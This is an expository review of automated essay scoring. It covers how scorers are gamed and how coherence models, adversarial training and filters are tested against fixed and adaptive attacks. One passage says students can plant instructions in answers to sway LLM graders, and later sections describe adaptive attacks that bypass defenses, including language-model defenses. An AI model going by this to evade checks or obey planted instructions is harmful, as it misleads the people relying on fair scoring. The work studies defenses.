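# Whether defenses of automated essay scorers withstand adaptive and LLM-assisted gaming

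## How essays are scored by machine, gamed and defended

An automated essay scorer is a program that predicts the mark a trained human rater would give an essay or short answer. Work on such programs goes back to the 1960s, and testing organizations now use them on graduate admission tests, English proficiency tests and state school exams, mostly to save time and money. When Texas redesigned its school tests to include six to seven times as many open-ended questions, it moved the first round of marking to a machine. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 the following year.

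Automated essay scorers have long been vulnerable to gaming, in which a writer produces text that earns a higher machine score than it deserves under the marking criteria. Designers have responded by modeling coherence, training scorers on gamed examples, and filtering out suspicious essays. How well each defense holds up seems to depend a good deal on the attacker. A researcher may try a list of tricks chosen beforehand (a fixed perturbation set), while a more determined person adjusts the text until it gets past both the scorer and its defense (an adaptive attack).

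### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest kind relies on hand-built features. Designers pick measurable properties of a text that tend to go with good writing, and a regression then finds the weight for each property that best reproduces human marks on a set of training essays. In its simplest form:

predicted mark = w₀ + w₁ × (number of sentences) + w₂ × (variety of vocabulary) + w₃ × (errors per 100 words) + …

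Some automated scorers use measurable features of an essay as stand-ins for qualities of good writing. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) gives typical examples: connectives such as "therefore" stand in for argumentative structure, and the ratio of distinct words to total words stands in for rich vocabulary. The best-known system of this kind is e-rater, from ETS (Educational Testing Service), the organization behind the GRE and TOEFL tests. The *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the features that represent each line of the marking criteria for the current TOEFL, a test of English for university applicants and others. "Relevant and well-elaborated explanations" is represented by the number of sentences, a measure of coherence, and the similarity of the answer to the essay question. Politeness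 is represented partly by a count of hedge words and modal verbs.

Neural scorers learn their own features instead of using a list chosen by people, so those features are hard to list. In one design, a developer starts from a network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, such as BERT or DeBERTa, and fine-tunes it on marked essays. The network splits the essay into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a string of numbers for each token, based partly on the surrounding text. A small final layer turns a summary of the whole essay into a mark, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between that mark and the human one. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) studies a BERT scorer and two earlier networks: SkipFlow, which tracks how related the text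 stays from one point to a later one, and a memory network, which stores sample answers for each grade and uses them to mark new ones.

An LLM grader uses a large language model to mark an answer or to extract the features that are marked. The developer typically gives the model a prompt containing the essay question, the marking criteria and perhaps a few marked samples. This approach may need few or no marked essays. However, the model receives the student's text through the same input as the developer's instructions, so a student can try to manipulate the mark by putting instructions in the answer, which would not work on a program that counts sentences. Ravindran and Choi also apply the term "LLM-based" to a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, although it takes no instructions and works like the other neural scorers above.

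### Why imitating human marks rewards proxies

Any scorer trained on marked essays learns to predict the human mark. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the state trains its engine on field-test answers to emulate how humans would score each question. A scorer trained this way learns whatever features correlate with high marks in those answers, whether or not they are the reason for the marks.

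Length is the standard example of a feature that students can game. Students with more to say usually write more, so longer essays tend to get higher marks, and a regression will give length a positive weight. This does little harm among honest essays. But if the weight is half a point per 100 words, a student who adds 200 words of padding gains a point without adding any content. Difficult vocabulary works in a similar way, and a neural scorer can learn the same shortcuts without a designer choosing them.

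Testing specialists call the ability a test is meant to measure its construct, and they call features unrelated to that ability construct-irrelevant. Essay length is the clearest example. Whether other features are relevant depends on the test. Hao (2026), a director of research at ETS, notes in the commentary *AI-assisted Writing* that grammar and word choice are part of the construct in many language tests, but are often only indirect signs of quality in tasks about argument and reasoning. An elegant but empty paragraph may therefore deserve some credit on a test of English and very little on the GRE, which is meant to measure critical thinking and analytical writing. Any claim that a scorer has overrated an essay depends on a view of what the test should measure.

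### How researchers measure agreement

The usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, which measures agreement between two sets of marks and penalizes large disagreements more heavily. It compares two totals. One is the sum of squared differences between the human and machine marks, essay by essay. The other is the sum one would expect after shuffling the machine's marks at random among the essays. With n essays, human marks h and machine marks m:

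QWK = 1 − Σᵢ(hᵢ − mᵢ)² ÷ [ (1/n) ΣᵢΣⱼ(hᵢ − mⱼ)² ]

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how closely machine marks agree with human marks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If a human marks four essays 1, 2, 2, 3 and a machine marks them 1, 2, 3, 3, the machine misses one essay by one point, so the squared differences add up to 1. Comparing every human mark with every machine mark gives sixteen squared differences that add up to 20, and dividing by the four essays gives 5, the total expected by chance. QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the machine instead gives 3, 2, 2, 3, it still matches the human on three of the four essays but misses the other by two points. Both totals are then 4, and QWK falls to 0.

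Two collections of student essays recur in this research, ASAP and PERSUADE 2.0. ASAP comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 Kaggle competition, and has 12,976 essays by students in grades 7 to 10 on eight questions. Two questions ask for an argument, two for a narrative and four for a response to a reading passage. Average essay length ranges from about 150 to 650 words across the questions, and the scoring scales range from 0–3 to 0–60, so a one-point gain on one question may not be comparable to a one-point gain on another. Researchers often report QWK averaged over the eight questions. PERSUADE 2.0 is newer and more uniform, with about 25,000 argumentative essays from grades 6 to 12, each given an overall human score from 1 to 6. The official split has 15,528 training essays and 10,356 test essays.

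The neural scorers that Singla and colleagues describe average between 0.74 and 0.78 on ASAP, and Ravindran and Choi's model reaches 0.87 on PERSUADE 2.0. These results are hard to compare because the datasets use different questions and scales.

A high QWK is also weak evidence that a scorer resists gaming. Both collections consist of ordinary student writing, so researchers who want gamed essays generally have to make their own. Even if a test set of 10,000 essays contained ten gamed ones, each scored two points too high, the QWK would barely change.

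Testing organizations' own checks share this limit. Texas requires its engine to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. For TOEFL writing, Manna and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between the machine and the average of two human raters, compared with 0.85 between the two raters. An average of two raters is less noisy than either alone, which slightly favors the machine. Both are reasonable tests of accuracy on the answers people normally write.

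### Gaming and false authorship

Gaming is easily confused with false authorship. In gaming, the scorer overrates a poor essay, and a careful human rater would catch the problem by reading closely. In false authorship, the essay is good and the scorer may mark it correctly, but a friend, a website or a language model wrote it instead of the student. A careful rater might find nothing wrong with such an essay, because the evidence lies in how the text was produced.

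Gaming and false authorship have different remedies. A scorer that judges reasoning better will reduce gaming, but it will not catch a well-argued essay that the student didn't write. A detector of machine-written text may catch false authorship but does not stop students from padding their own essays.

Language models blur the line between gaming a scorer and false authorship because a single essay can be both. Content-poor text, meaning fluent, on-topic writing that says little and would earn a low mark from a careful rater, is gaming if a scorer rewards it, and it is also false authorship if the student passes it off as unaided work. *AI-generated Essays* (2024), a study of model-written answers to GRE essay questions, examines how raters and e-rater score such essays separately from whether software can detect them. Evidence on one question does not settle the other, because even detecting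 99 percent of these essays would not make a scorer any less likely to reward content-poor text.

### Three families of defense

A coherence model scores how well neighboring sentences follow from one another. Developers commonly train one to score original passages higher than copies with the sentences shuffled. Its output can be added to the essay scorer as a feature, or the two models can be trained together as a single network. This defense suits text assembled from parts that do not belong together, such as memorized paragraphs, sentences in arbitrary order, or the output of BABEL, a program that generates grammatical nonsense essays. It is less clear that it helps against writing whose sentences connect smoothly but say nothing.

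Adversarial training changes the scorer itself. Developers manipulate honest essays, for example by repeating paragraphs or inserting irrelevant sentences, label each result with the score it deserves, and retrain the scorer on the enlarged set. Choosing the label takes some judgment, since an essay worth 4 with its last paragraph pasted in twice may deserve a 4, a 3 or a zero, depending on the criteria. The larger uncertainty is whether the scorer learns to penalize padding in general or only the kinds in the examples. Testing it on more padding of the same kinds cannot distinguish the two.

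A filter leaves the scorer alone and adds a separate check that flags unusual essays for a zero, a warning or a human rater. Testing organizations describe filters more openly than any other defense. The Texas engine attaches "condition codes" to answers that are too short, mostly duplicated, copied from the reading passage, apparently off-topic, or written in words that do not overlap with the training answers. Under the rules in Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, an essay on the PTE Academic English test earns no points if it is on a completely different topic, runs under 120 words, or relies so heavily on memorized material that it fails to address the question. Filters can also flag honest essays as gaming. If a filter wrongly flags one honest essay in a hundred, a test with 100,000 honest writers produces 1,000 false flags. That may be tolerable in Texas, where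 a flagged answer goes to a person, but it would be much harder to defend where the flag determines the score.

### Where the machine marks alone

Among the large tests, the Duolingo English Test relies most on machine scoring. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) states that AI scores every answer, and that off-topic, near-empty or heavily repetitive answers receive very low scores. Proctors check each test and approve the session before Duolingo releases the result, but the guide does not describe any human scoring.

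In Texas's hybrid system, the engine marks every English-language answer first, and at least a quarter then go to human scorers, whose marks replace the machine's. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported the same minimum this September. Answers with condition codes or low confidence also go to humans, though low confidence often means only that an answer is on the border between two marks. A gamed answer that the engine marks confidently and without a code will reach a person only if it falls in the share sent for monitoring. Families can request a human rescore, but they have no reason to when the score is too high.

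ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2025) says that its AI engine scores writing, with human ratings used for training and oversight. Manna and colleagues describe raters stepping in when the engine's confidence is low, and regular reviews of a random sample. But the same manual also says that ETS sends each test taker's responses to more than one rater. It is unclear from these documents how many TOEFL essays get a human score.

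PTE Academic combines automated scoring with human evaluation "for certain tasks" and uses only human raters when a candidate asks for a rescore. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* describes an e-rater score as part of the evaluation, and adds that content experts and analysts using similarity-detection software review every essay.

How the human and machine scores are combined matters as much as whether a human reads the essay. ETS has used a "check" design, in which the machine's score only decides whether a second person reads the essay, and the reported score comes entirely from people. An attacker who fools the machine gains nothing directly and may trigger an extra reading. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for letting the machine's score count toward the reported one. Machine-only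 scoring passes on all of any inflation in the machine's score, while the contributory design passes on part of it unless the human and machine scores differ enough to bring in another rater.

Proctoring can make it difficult to have a language model write the answer during a test, but it does not stop a student from typing padding or a memorized paragraph. For TOEFL at home, ETS uses a live remote proctor, a second camera and software that blocks other applications and pasting into the answer box. The GRE at home also has a human proctor and a software scan, according to ETS's *GRE® Information Bulletin* (2026). In unproctored settings such as homework, a student can have a model draft the essay and revise it as often as the deadline allows, and Hao expects AI-written text to trouble scorers most there.

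Even when a test is proctored, test takers may be able to rehearse beforehand. For US$20, ETS's *ScoreItNow!™ Online Writing Practice Service for the GRE® General Test* offers immediate e-rater scores on essays about two GRE topics. The service is meant for practice, but people can also use it to learn a little about what e-rater rewards.

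## What fixed tests and adaptive tests can each show

A scorer and its filter work as one system, and a gamed essay has to get past both. Let m(x) be the machine's mark for an essay x, h(x) the mark a careful human rater would give it, and f(x) a switch that is 1 if the filter flags the essay and 0 if it does not. If every flagged essay goes to a person who gives it the mark it deserves, the attacker's gain is

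gain(x) = [1 − f(x)] × [m(x) − h(x)]

An essay worth 2 that the machine marks 5 gains three points if the filter misses it and nothing if the filter flags it. Where a flag means an automatic zero, the attacker also loses the 2 points the essay deserved. Coherence models and adversarial training lower the machine's mark, m(x). A system that relies on them alone never flags an essay, so f(x) = 0 for every essay.

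To test a filter, a researcher typically chooses some tricks, applies each one to a batch of essays, and averages the detection rates. An attacker cares more about the lowest rate. If a hypothetical filter catches three tricks 99%, 80% and 20% of the time, the average is 66%, but an attacker who learns these rates will use only the third trick and be caught 20% of the time. The average also depends on which tricks the researcher chose. Adding two more that the filter catches 99% of the time would raise the average to 79%, but the attacker would still be caught only 20% of the time.

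An attacker wants points, so the lowest catch rate isn't quite the right measure either. Suppose the filter catches the second trick four times in five and the third one time in five. If the second adds a full point and the third adds a tenth of a point, their expected gains are 0.2 and 0.08, so the second is the better choice. Even the worst result on a fixed list can be too optimistic, because there may be a trick not on the list that the filter never catches.

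If the list matched the tricks students use today, in the right proportions, the average would estimate the share of current gaming that the filter catches. That estimate would be useful to a testing organization, but it would hold only until students changed their habits.

Detection rates also mean little without the rate of false flags. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, ran an ETS filter over 434,656 essays from real high-stakes tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in a thousand of those writers was gaming the test and that the hypothetical filter wrongly flags 1% of honest essays. It would flag about 4,340 honest essays. At the average detection rate of 66%, it would also catch about 290 gamed essays, or one for every 15 honest essays it flagged. If the attackers all used the third trick, it would catch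 87, or one for every 50. The ETS filter raised far fewer false flags, with only 76 flags in total, but its designers built it to recognize a single trick.

### When a high mark counts as gaming

An attack on an essay scorer counts only if human raters would give the same text a low mark, because changes to an essay can improve it. A student who inserts three relevant sentences from memory, for example, may deserve a higher mark. In image recognition, where much of the theory of testing defenses comes from, the attacker's changes are too small to affect the right answer. A person still sees a bus when the program labels the altered picture an ostrich.

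Having people mark the gamed essays, ideally without knowing which ones they are, is expensive, but without those marks a researcher has to assume what each essay deserved. Human marks can also change what a result means. If raters give a fluent, empty essay a 5 and the machine does too, the machine has reproduced its training correctly, and the fault lies with the raters or the marking criteria.

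*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) does not treat off-topic answers as strictly gaming, because test takers may have misunderstood the question or typed into the wrong box. A filter that catches every off-topic answer may be useful, but this is only weak evidence that it would stop someone trying to beat the scorer.

### A fixed list in practice

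The most thorough fixed perturbation set for essays is probably the one that Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, built from the ASAP essays. It contains fifteen tests:

- Eight add material to an essay: Wikipedia sentences on the topic, Wikipedia sentences off the topic, repeated sentences, song lyrics, excerpts from speeches by public figures, lines from reading passages, true facts, and false claims.
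- Three delete material, from the beginning, from the end, or at random.
- Three modify the text, by damaging the grammar, swapping words for ill-fitting synonyms (a "happy" man becomes a "grinning" man), or shuffling the sentences.
- One replaces the essay with output from BABEL, the nonsense generator.

In most of these tests, the researcher chooses how much of the essay to change, up to 25% of its length, and whether to make the change near the start, middle or end. Kabra and colleagues applied the tests to 2,600 original answers and compared each scorer's marks before and after. They report the share of essays whose mark rose, the share whose mark fell, and the average size of the rises and of the falls.

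The five scorers behaved very differently. EASE, an open-source program with hand-built features, raised its mark for about 82% of the altered essays. A memory network raised its marks for about half and lowered them for the other half, often by large amounts. A simpler recurrent network, which reads the essay word by word and averages the results, lowered its mark for more than 90% of the essays with added material. The scorers generally treated added song lyrics or off-topic sentences no differently from relevant sentences. On BABEL essays, which Kabra and colleagues think deserve zero, a BERT scorer averaged 5.6 on a question with a 1–6 scale, while SkipFlow averaged 2.0.

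The recurrent network's result may reflect robustness, but a scorer that lowered its mark after any change would also do well, because none of the fifteen changes improves an essay. To separate the two explanations, the toolkit would need to include some revisions that improve the essay and so should raise its mark.

Kabra and colleagues surveyed 200 people on eight of the tests. They write that every participant marked the altered essays lower, but their table shows that the share who did so ranged from 68.6% for shuffled sentences to 91.8% for song lyrics, and 14.5% gave the shuffled essays a higher mark than the originals. The average drop in marks ranged from about 16% for repeated sentences to about 40% for damaged grammar. The tests seem to make essays worse for most readers, but to different degrees, so a scorer that barely reacts to a few repeated sentences has made a smaller mistake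 than one that ignores broken grammar.

With a list like this, researchers can compare scorers on identical essays, and another team can easily rerun the tests whenever a scorer changes. Researchers still use this design. For example, *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examines how a chosen set of construct-irrelevant factors affects a scorer built on a large language model. Failing a test on the list is strong evidence of a weakness, but passing all of them is much weaker evidence of strength, because the list was complete before anyone tried to get around the defense.

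### How image researchers came to test adaptively

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem early. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten methods for detecting doctored images, which play the same role as a filter on essays. They considered three attackers: one who does not know the detector exists, one who knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained but cannot inspect it, and one who knows everything about it. One detector caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's doctored images of handwritten digits, but the fully informed attacker evaded it every time by changing the images only about 10% more. On a harder set of color photographs, the same kind of detector had to wrongly flag 40% of unaltered images to catch 70% of the unaware attacker's.

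A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. The standard attack on an image classifier follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would shift the classifier's output. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless to attackers, which stopped the standard attack but left the underlying weakness in place. With modified attacks, the researchers defeated six of these seven defenses completely and the other partly. One defense's accuracy was 80% under its developers' attack but 30% under the new one. Its developers had used adversarial training, but against a weak attack, so the classifier had not learned to resist a stronger one.

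Later work follows Athalye and colleagues in defining an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the stated assumptions about the attacker. Athalye and colleagues could not break the claims of the remaining two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, so a defense can survive an adaptive test.

Most designers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed all thirteen of the newer defenses they selected, almost all of which had already gone through some adaptive test. Designers had commonly reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one. The better attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own, but each had to be fitted to its target,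 and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate the process. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) also bypassed twelve defenses for language models, with success rates above 90% for most, although the majority of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Four levels of test

For essay scoring, it is useful to sort the tests a defense might go through into four levels:

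1. **New essays altered by the same trick.** The designer trains or tunes the defense on some padded essays and tests it on others padded in the same way. A good result shows that the defense has learned the trick and not just the particular essays.
2. **A kind of trick absent from training.** The designer leaves out one kind of manipulation, such as inserted quotations, and tests on that.
3. **Informed attackers.** People who know how the scorer works write whatever they think will beat it, and human raters mark the results.
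4. **Search or rewriting against the scorer with its defense switched on.** A program or a person revises the text repeatedly, keeping the changes that raise the final mark after the filter has run.

A medical testing study shows how much the choice between the first two levels can matter. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a grader that compares each answer with human-marked examples and copies the mark of the closest match. They generated wrong answers in three ways: copying words from the question, summarizing the patient's case, and listing correct and incorrect answers together. Then they trained the grader either on all three tricks or on two of them, keeping the third for the test. The table gives the share of gamed answers that the grader accepted as correct.

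| Trick | Before training | After training on all three | After training on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Several answers at once | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training on all three tricks helped in every case. When the researchers left a trick out of training, the gains for summaries and multiple answers mostly survived, but the gain for copied words disappeared. The result for summaries may slightly overstate how well the defense works, since a summary and a string of copied words both draw on the same case description. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, warns against counting near-identical attacks as separate tests, and the same caution applies to held-out tricks. The grader's accuracy on real answers stayed at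 about 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it had not simply become stricter with everyone.

The human-rating condition is fairly easy to meet for short answers, since a diagnosis is right or wrong. Even so, three of the nearly 16,000 generated answers that the team labeled incorrect exactly matched answers that human markers had accepted. More of the labels would probably be wrong for essays, where the deserved mark is a matter of judgment.

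Informed attackers can combine tricks and use ones that are not on the designer's list. But knowing how the scorer works is different from knowing about the defense. Someone who learns that a scorer rewards length may paste in the same paragraph several times, and a filter for repeated text will catch it. An attacker who knows about the filter will reword each copy. A filter for high perplexity (text that a language model finds surprising) may stop strings of rare words but pass fluent padding. A study can therefore recruit skilled, well-briefed attackers and still not test the defense adaptively, if nobody told them about it or if the designers added it afterwards.

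The difference between fixed and adaptive tests is easy to miss because both can be called "adversarial". Adapting to an essay scorer's defenses may take very little work. Texas publishes its list of condition codes, including the one for mostly duplicated answers, so a student there could adapt to part of the defense by reading a public document.

The levels are not a strict ranking of difficulty. A search program with a poor goal, such as raising the scorer's mark without also avoiding the filter, may do worse than a good writer working for an afternoon.

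### Knowledge, feedback and tries

A result at any of these levels is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities in advance, because otherwise no experiment could disprove the claims made for a defense. Someone gaming an essay scorer wants a higher mark than the text deserves, and has narrower capabilities than attackers in many security problems. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), on language models that evaluate other texts, describes an attacker who controls their own answer but cannot alter the judge or its prompt, which is close to a test taker's position.

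Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. Designers may keep a small secret if they can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by submitting inputs. A filter's exact threshold might qualify if the test gives little feedback, but the filter's existence does not, since test takers will eventually notice it or read about it.

Feedback and repeated tries let an attacker learn. In the invented example, a student who uses the third trick once has a 20% chance of detection. If the student can see the result and submit again, and the two attempts are independent, the chance that the filter catches both is 4%. Different essays may also have different weak points. Suppose one trick gets half of a set of essays past a filter, and a second trick gets the other half past. Each trick alone succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who can try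 both always succeeds. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues want researchers to take the best attack on each example and then average across examples, rather than average each attack's results and report the best average.

An automated search can make a very large number of tries. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which covers programs that rank search results or rate language models' answers, allowed up to 256 candidate edits at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates for one text. With fewer tries, the same programs could look more robust than they are. A simple check is to double the number of tries. If the success rate rises, the original test stopped too early. It also makes sense to run the attack on the scorer without its defense, because an attack that fails there can't show whether the defense works.

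It is less clear how much of this applies to a student. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing test should let the attacker submit inputs and see results, and should not artificially cap the attacker's computing power. In a proctored exam, however, the limits are real, because the student submits once, sees no mark until later, and cannot run a program at the desk. A defense that fails a test allowing 131,000 tries might therefore still work well enough in the exam room.

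An attacker can do the searching before the exam. Carlini and Wagner's partly informed attacker trains a substitute for the system, beats the substitute, and hopes that the same attack works on the original. Someone with the public ASAP or PERSUADE essays could do this for an essay scorer, although the attack might not carry over to a commercial one. The student then needs something they can remember and reuse on an unknown question. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* prints an example, a ready-made introduction with blanks for the topic. For a proctored test, the most useful adaptive attack may be to search for the best template of this kind, then try it on new questions with the filter running. For homework, the heavier search is closer to the real threat.

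A test should also use an attack that students could carry out. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, a reply to the ETS filter study, objects that the filter solves a nonexistent problem, because BABEL is a research tool that no student could use in an exam. Cahill and colleagues also thought it unlikely that a student would write such incoherent text in a test. Their filter's perfect detection rate on BABEL essays therefore measures its performance against an attack that neither side expects in an exam.

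## Coherence models tested on shuffled essays

Putting the sentences of a good essay in random order leaves its vocabulary, grammar and length unchanged but makes its argument incoherent. Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, found that a neural scorer that did well on ordinary essays could not tell the shuffled versions from the originals. They then built a coherence model to detect shuffled essays and trained it together with the scorer. They knew of no earlier work on gaming neural scorers.

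Other scorers have the same weakness. Kabra and colleagues also ran shuffled essays through SkipFlow, which has built-in coherence features. Sentence order made little difference to a transformer scorer from 2025.

### How the joint model works

The scorer, which Taghipour and Ng published in 2016, is a recurrent network that averages its word-by-word outputs over the whole essay. Averaging probably explains much of its insensitivity to order, because rearranging the parts changes an average little.

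The coherence model works in four steps:

1. A second recurrent network reads each sentence, and its state at the last word becomes a vector of 100 numbers that stands for the sentence.
2. The model joins the vectors of three neighboring sentences into a window. An essay of 12 sentences has 10 overlapping windows (sentences 1–3, 2–4, and so on).
3. A small layer gives each window a score between 0 and 1. On its own, the model learns from windows labeled 1 if they come from an original essay and 0 if they come from a shuffled one.
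4. The essay's coherence score is the average of its window scores.

An earlier model by Li and Hovy multiplied the window scores, so a single window near zero could pull the whole text's score close to zero. Farag and colleagues averaged the scores instead because they wanted to measure degrees of coherence, and averaging did better when they compared essays with one another. However, with averaging, a text that breaks down in only a few places can still score well.

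In the joint version, the scorer and the coherence model share the layer that turns words into numbers, and every training essay needs an essay label and a coherence label. For an honest essay, both are the human mark, rescaled to 0–1. This assumes that well-written essays are generally coherent. A shuffled essay keeps the original's essay label, but its coherence label is 0. An essay marked 5 on a 1–6 scale therefore has the labels 0.8 and 0.8, and its shuffled copy has 0.8 and 0.

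It may seem odd to teach a scorer that a scrambled essay deserves 0.8. The reason is that the defense relies on a gap between the two outputs. If e(x) is the predicted essay score and c(x) the predicted coherence score, the system flags an essay when

e(x) − c(x) > t

and gives it a zero. Keeping the original mark stops the scoring half from reacting to the shuffling, so the coherence half has to do that work. Farag and colleagues also tried labeling the shuffled essays zero on both counts. The scorer became too ready to predict zeros, and its QWK on ordinary essays fell to 0.449. The flag stopped working too, because two halves with identical labels make nearly identical predictions.

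The threshold t is the average gap among the shuffled essays in a development set, which the researchers kept separate from the training essays for tuning. This threshold is high enough that, if the gaps are spread evenly around their average, about half of all shuffled essays fall below it and go undetected.

### What the shuffling experiment found

Farag and colleagues chose high-scoring essays from each of the eight ASAP questions (at least 5 on the 1–6 scale, for example) and made ten shuffled versions of each. That gave 2,081 originals and 20,810 shuffled essays. They trained on only four shuffled versions of each essay, because using all ten hurt ordinary scoring and hardly affected detection, but they tested on all ten.

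Besides QWK on ordinary essays, they measured how often a system ranked an original above a shuffled essay. Random guessing would give 0.5. One version of this measure compares each original only with its own shuffled copies, and the other compares it with every shuffled essay in the test data.

| System | QWK on ordinary essays | Original ranked above its own copies | Original ranked above any shuffled essay |
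|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scorer | 0.739 | 0.430 | 0.473 |
| Coherence model alone | not applicable | 0.946 | 0.689 |
| Scorer and coherence model trained separately, then combined | 0.719 | 0.614 | 0.567 |
| Scorer and coherence model trained jointly | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.777 |

The plain scorer did slightly worse than guessing. Joint training raised the ranking accuracy a good deal and lowered QWK by 0.015, a drop that was not statistically significant. The coherence model alone looks nearly perfect in the second column and much weaker in the third, which is closer to an exam because the system sees one essay and has no original to compare it with.

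The joint system wrongly flagged 0.382% of the ordinary essays, or about 50 of the 12,976. When the two halves did not share their first layer, the rate rose to 1% and false flags were more common among long essays. Even the lower rate would be awkward in practice, since flagged essays get a zero.

Farag and colleagues do not report how many shuffled essays the threshold caught, but the ranking accuracy of 0.770 implies that it flagged roughly 54% to 60% of them. This estimate assumes that the rankings use the final marks, that flagged essays always lose because they get zero, and that unflagged ones beat their originals about half the time or slightly more, as they did with the plain scorer. The result is consistent with a threshold set at the average gap. A lower threshold would have caught more shuffled essays but also produced more false flags, and the paper gives no figures for that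 trade-off.

This is the first of the four test levels. Comparing each original with all the shuffled essays makes the ranking harder, but the test still includes only the kind of damage the system was trained on.

### A well-ordered essay that says nothing

Suppose the question is whether schools should require uniforms, and a student writes:

> School uniforms are an important issue in education today. This issue affects students, parents and teachers. Because it affects so many people, schools should consider it carefully. Careful consideration will help them reach the right decision. The right decision, in turn, will benefit everyone involved.

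Each sentence picks up a word or idea from the one before, and none gives a reason for or against uniforms. Suppose the essay continues like this for 12 sentences and a careful rater would give it a 2 out of 6.

The numbers in this example are invented. Because the essay is long and smooth, the scorer predicts 0.8, which is a 5. Seven of the ten windows get 0.8 for coherence and three get 0.6, for an average of 0.74. The gap between the predicted score and the average coherence is 0.06. If the threshold is 0.5, the gap is well below it, so the essay keeps its 5 and the student gains three points.

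If the same 12 sentences are shuffled and the average window score drops to 0.2, the gap becomes 0.6 and the essay gets a zero, although its content is no thinner than before. The rule penalizes disorder, and this student has no reason to write in a disordered way.

The coherence half would have to score the ordered version very low to change the outcome, since even a score of 0.35 would leave a gap of only 0.45. Such a low score is unlikely because, on honest essays, the coherence half was trained with the human mark as its label. It can therefore learn the same shortcuts as the scoring half, such as rewarding length, and any error the two halves share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

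The coherence score cannot go below zero, so the gap between it and the essay score can never be larger than the essay score. With a threshold of 0.5, the system therefore cannot flag any essay it marks 3 or lower on the 1–6 scale, no matter how scrambled it is. Farag and colleagues shuffled only high-scoring essays, so their test could not reveal this weakness.

Text that is incoherent in only a few places can also get past the model. Farag and colleagues mention that experts who tried to trick e-rater did best by repeating a few well-written paragraphs. Suppose a student types one good five-sentence paragraph three times. The essay has 13 windows, and only four of them cross a join between copies. If an intact window scores 0.8 and one that crosses a join scores 0.1, the average is 0.58. If the scorer again predicts 0.8, the gap is 0.22 and the essay passes. Multiplying the window scores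 instead of averaging them would lower the result far more, but it would do the same to an honest essay with one clumsy transition.

### Adding a check for relevance

*Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (Liu, Xu and Zhu, 2019) takes up the idea and adds a defense against off-topic essays. Its first stage has three networks with the same basic design, each reading the essay sentence by sentence. One predicts the overall mark. The second predicts coherence, with the human mark as the label for honest essays and 0 for shuffled ones. The third reads the essay question followed by the essay and predicts relevance, with a label of 0 for essays on a different question.

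The second stage combines these three scores with hand-built features such as length, grammar errors and vocabulary size. It feeds them all to boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees learn how much a low coherence or relevance score should lower the mark, without a preset threshold.

The test sets contained as many gamed essays as honest ones, and every gamed essay had a deserved mark of zero. These are the QWK figures, averaged over the ASAP questions:

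| System | Shuffled essays added | Off-topic essays added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-mark network only | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Hand-built features only | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.651 | 0.883 | 0.709 |

The gain is very large, but the makeup of the test sets exaggerates the contrast. Suppose honest marks average 6 on a 0–10 scale, with a standard deviation of 2. A scorer that matched the human mark on every honest essay, and gave each shuffled copy the same mark as its original, would have a QWK of only 0.17. So the low figures in the first two rows are about what to expect from any decent scorer that ignores sentence order.

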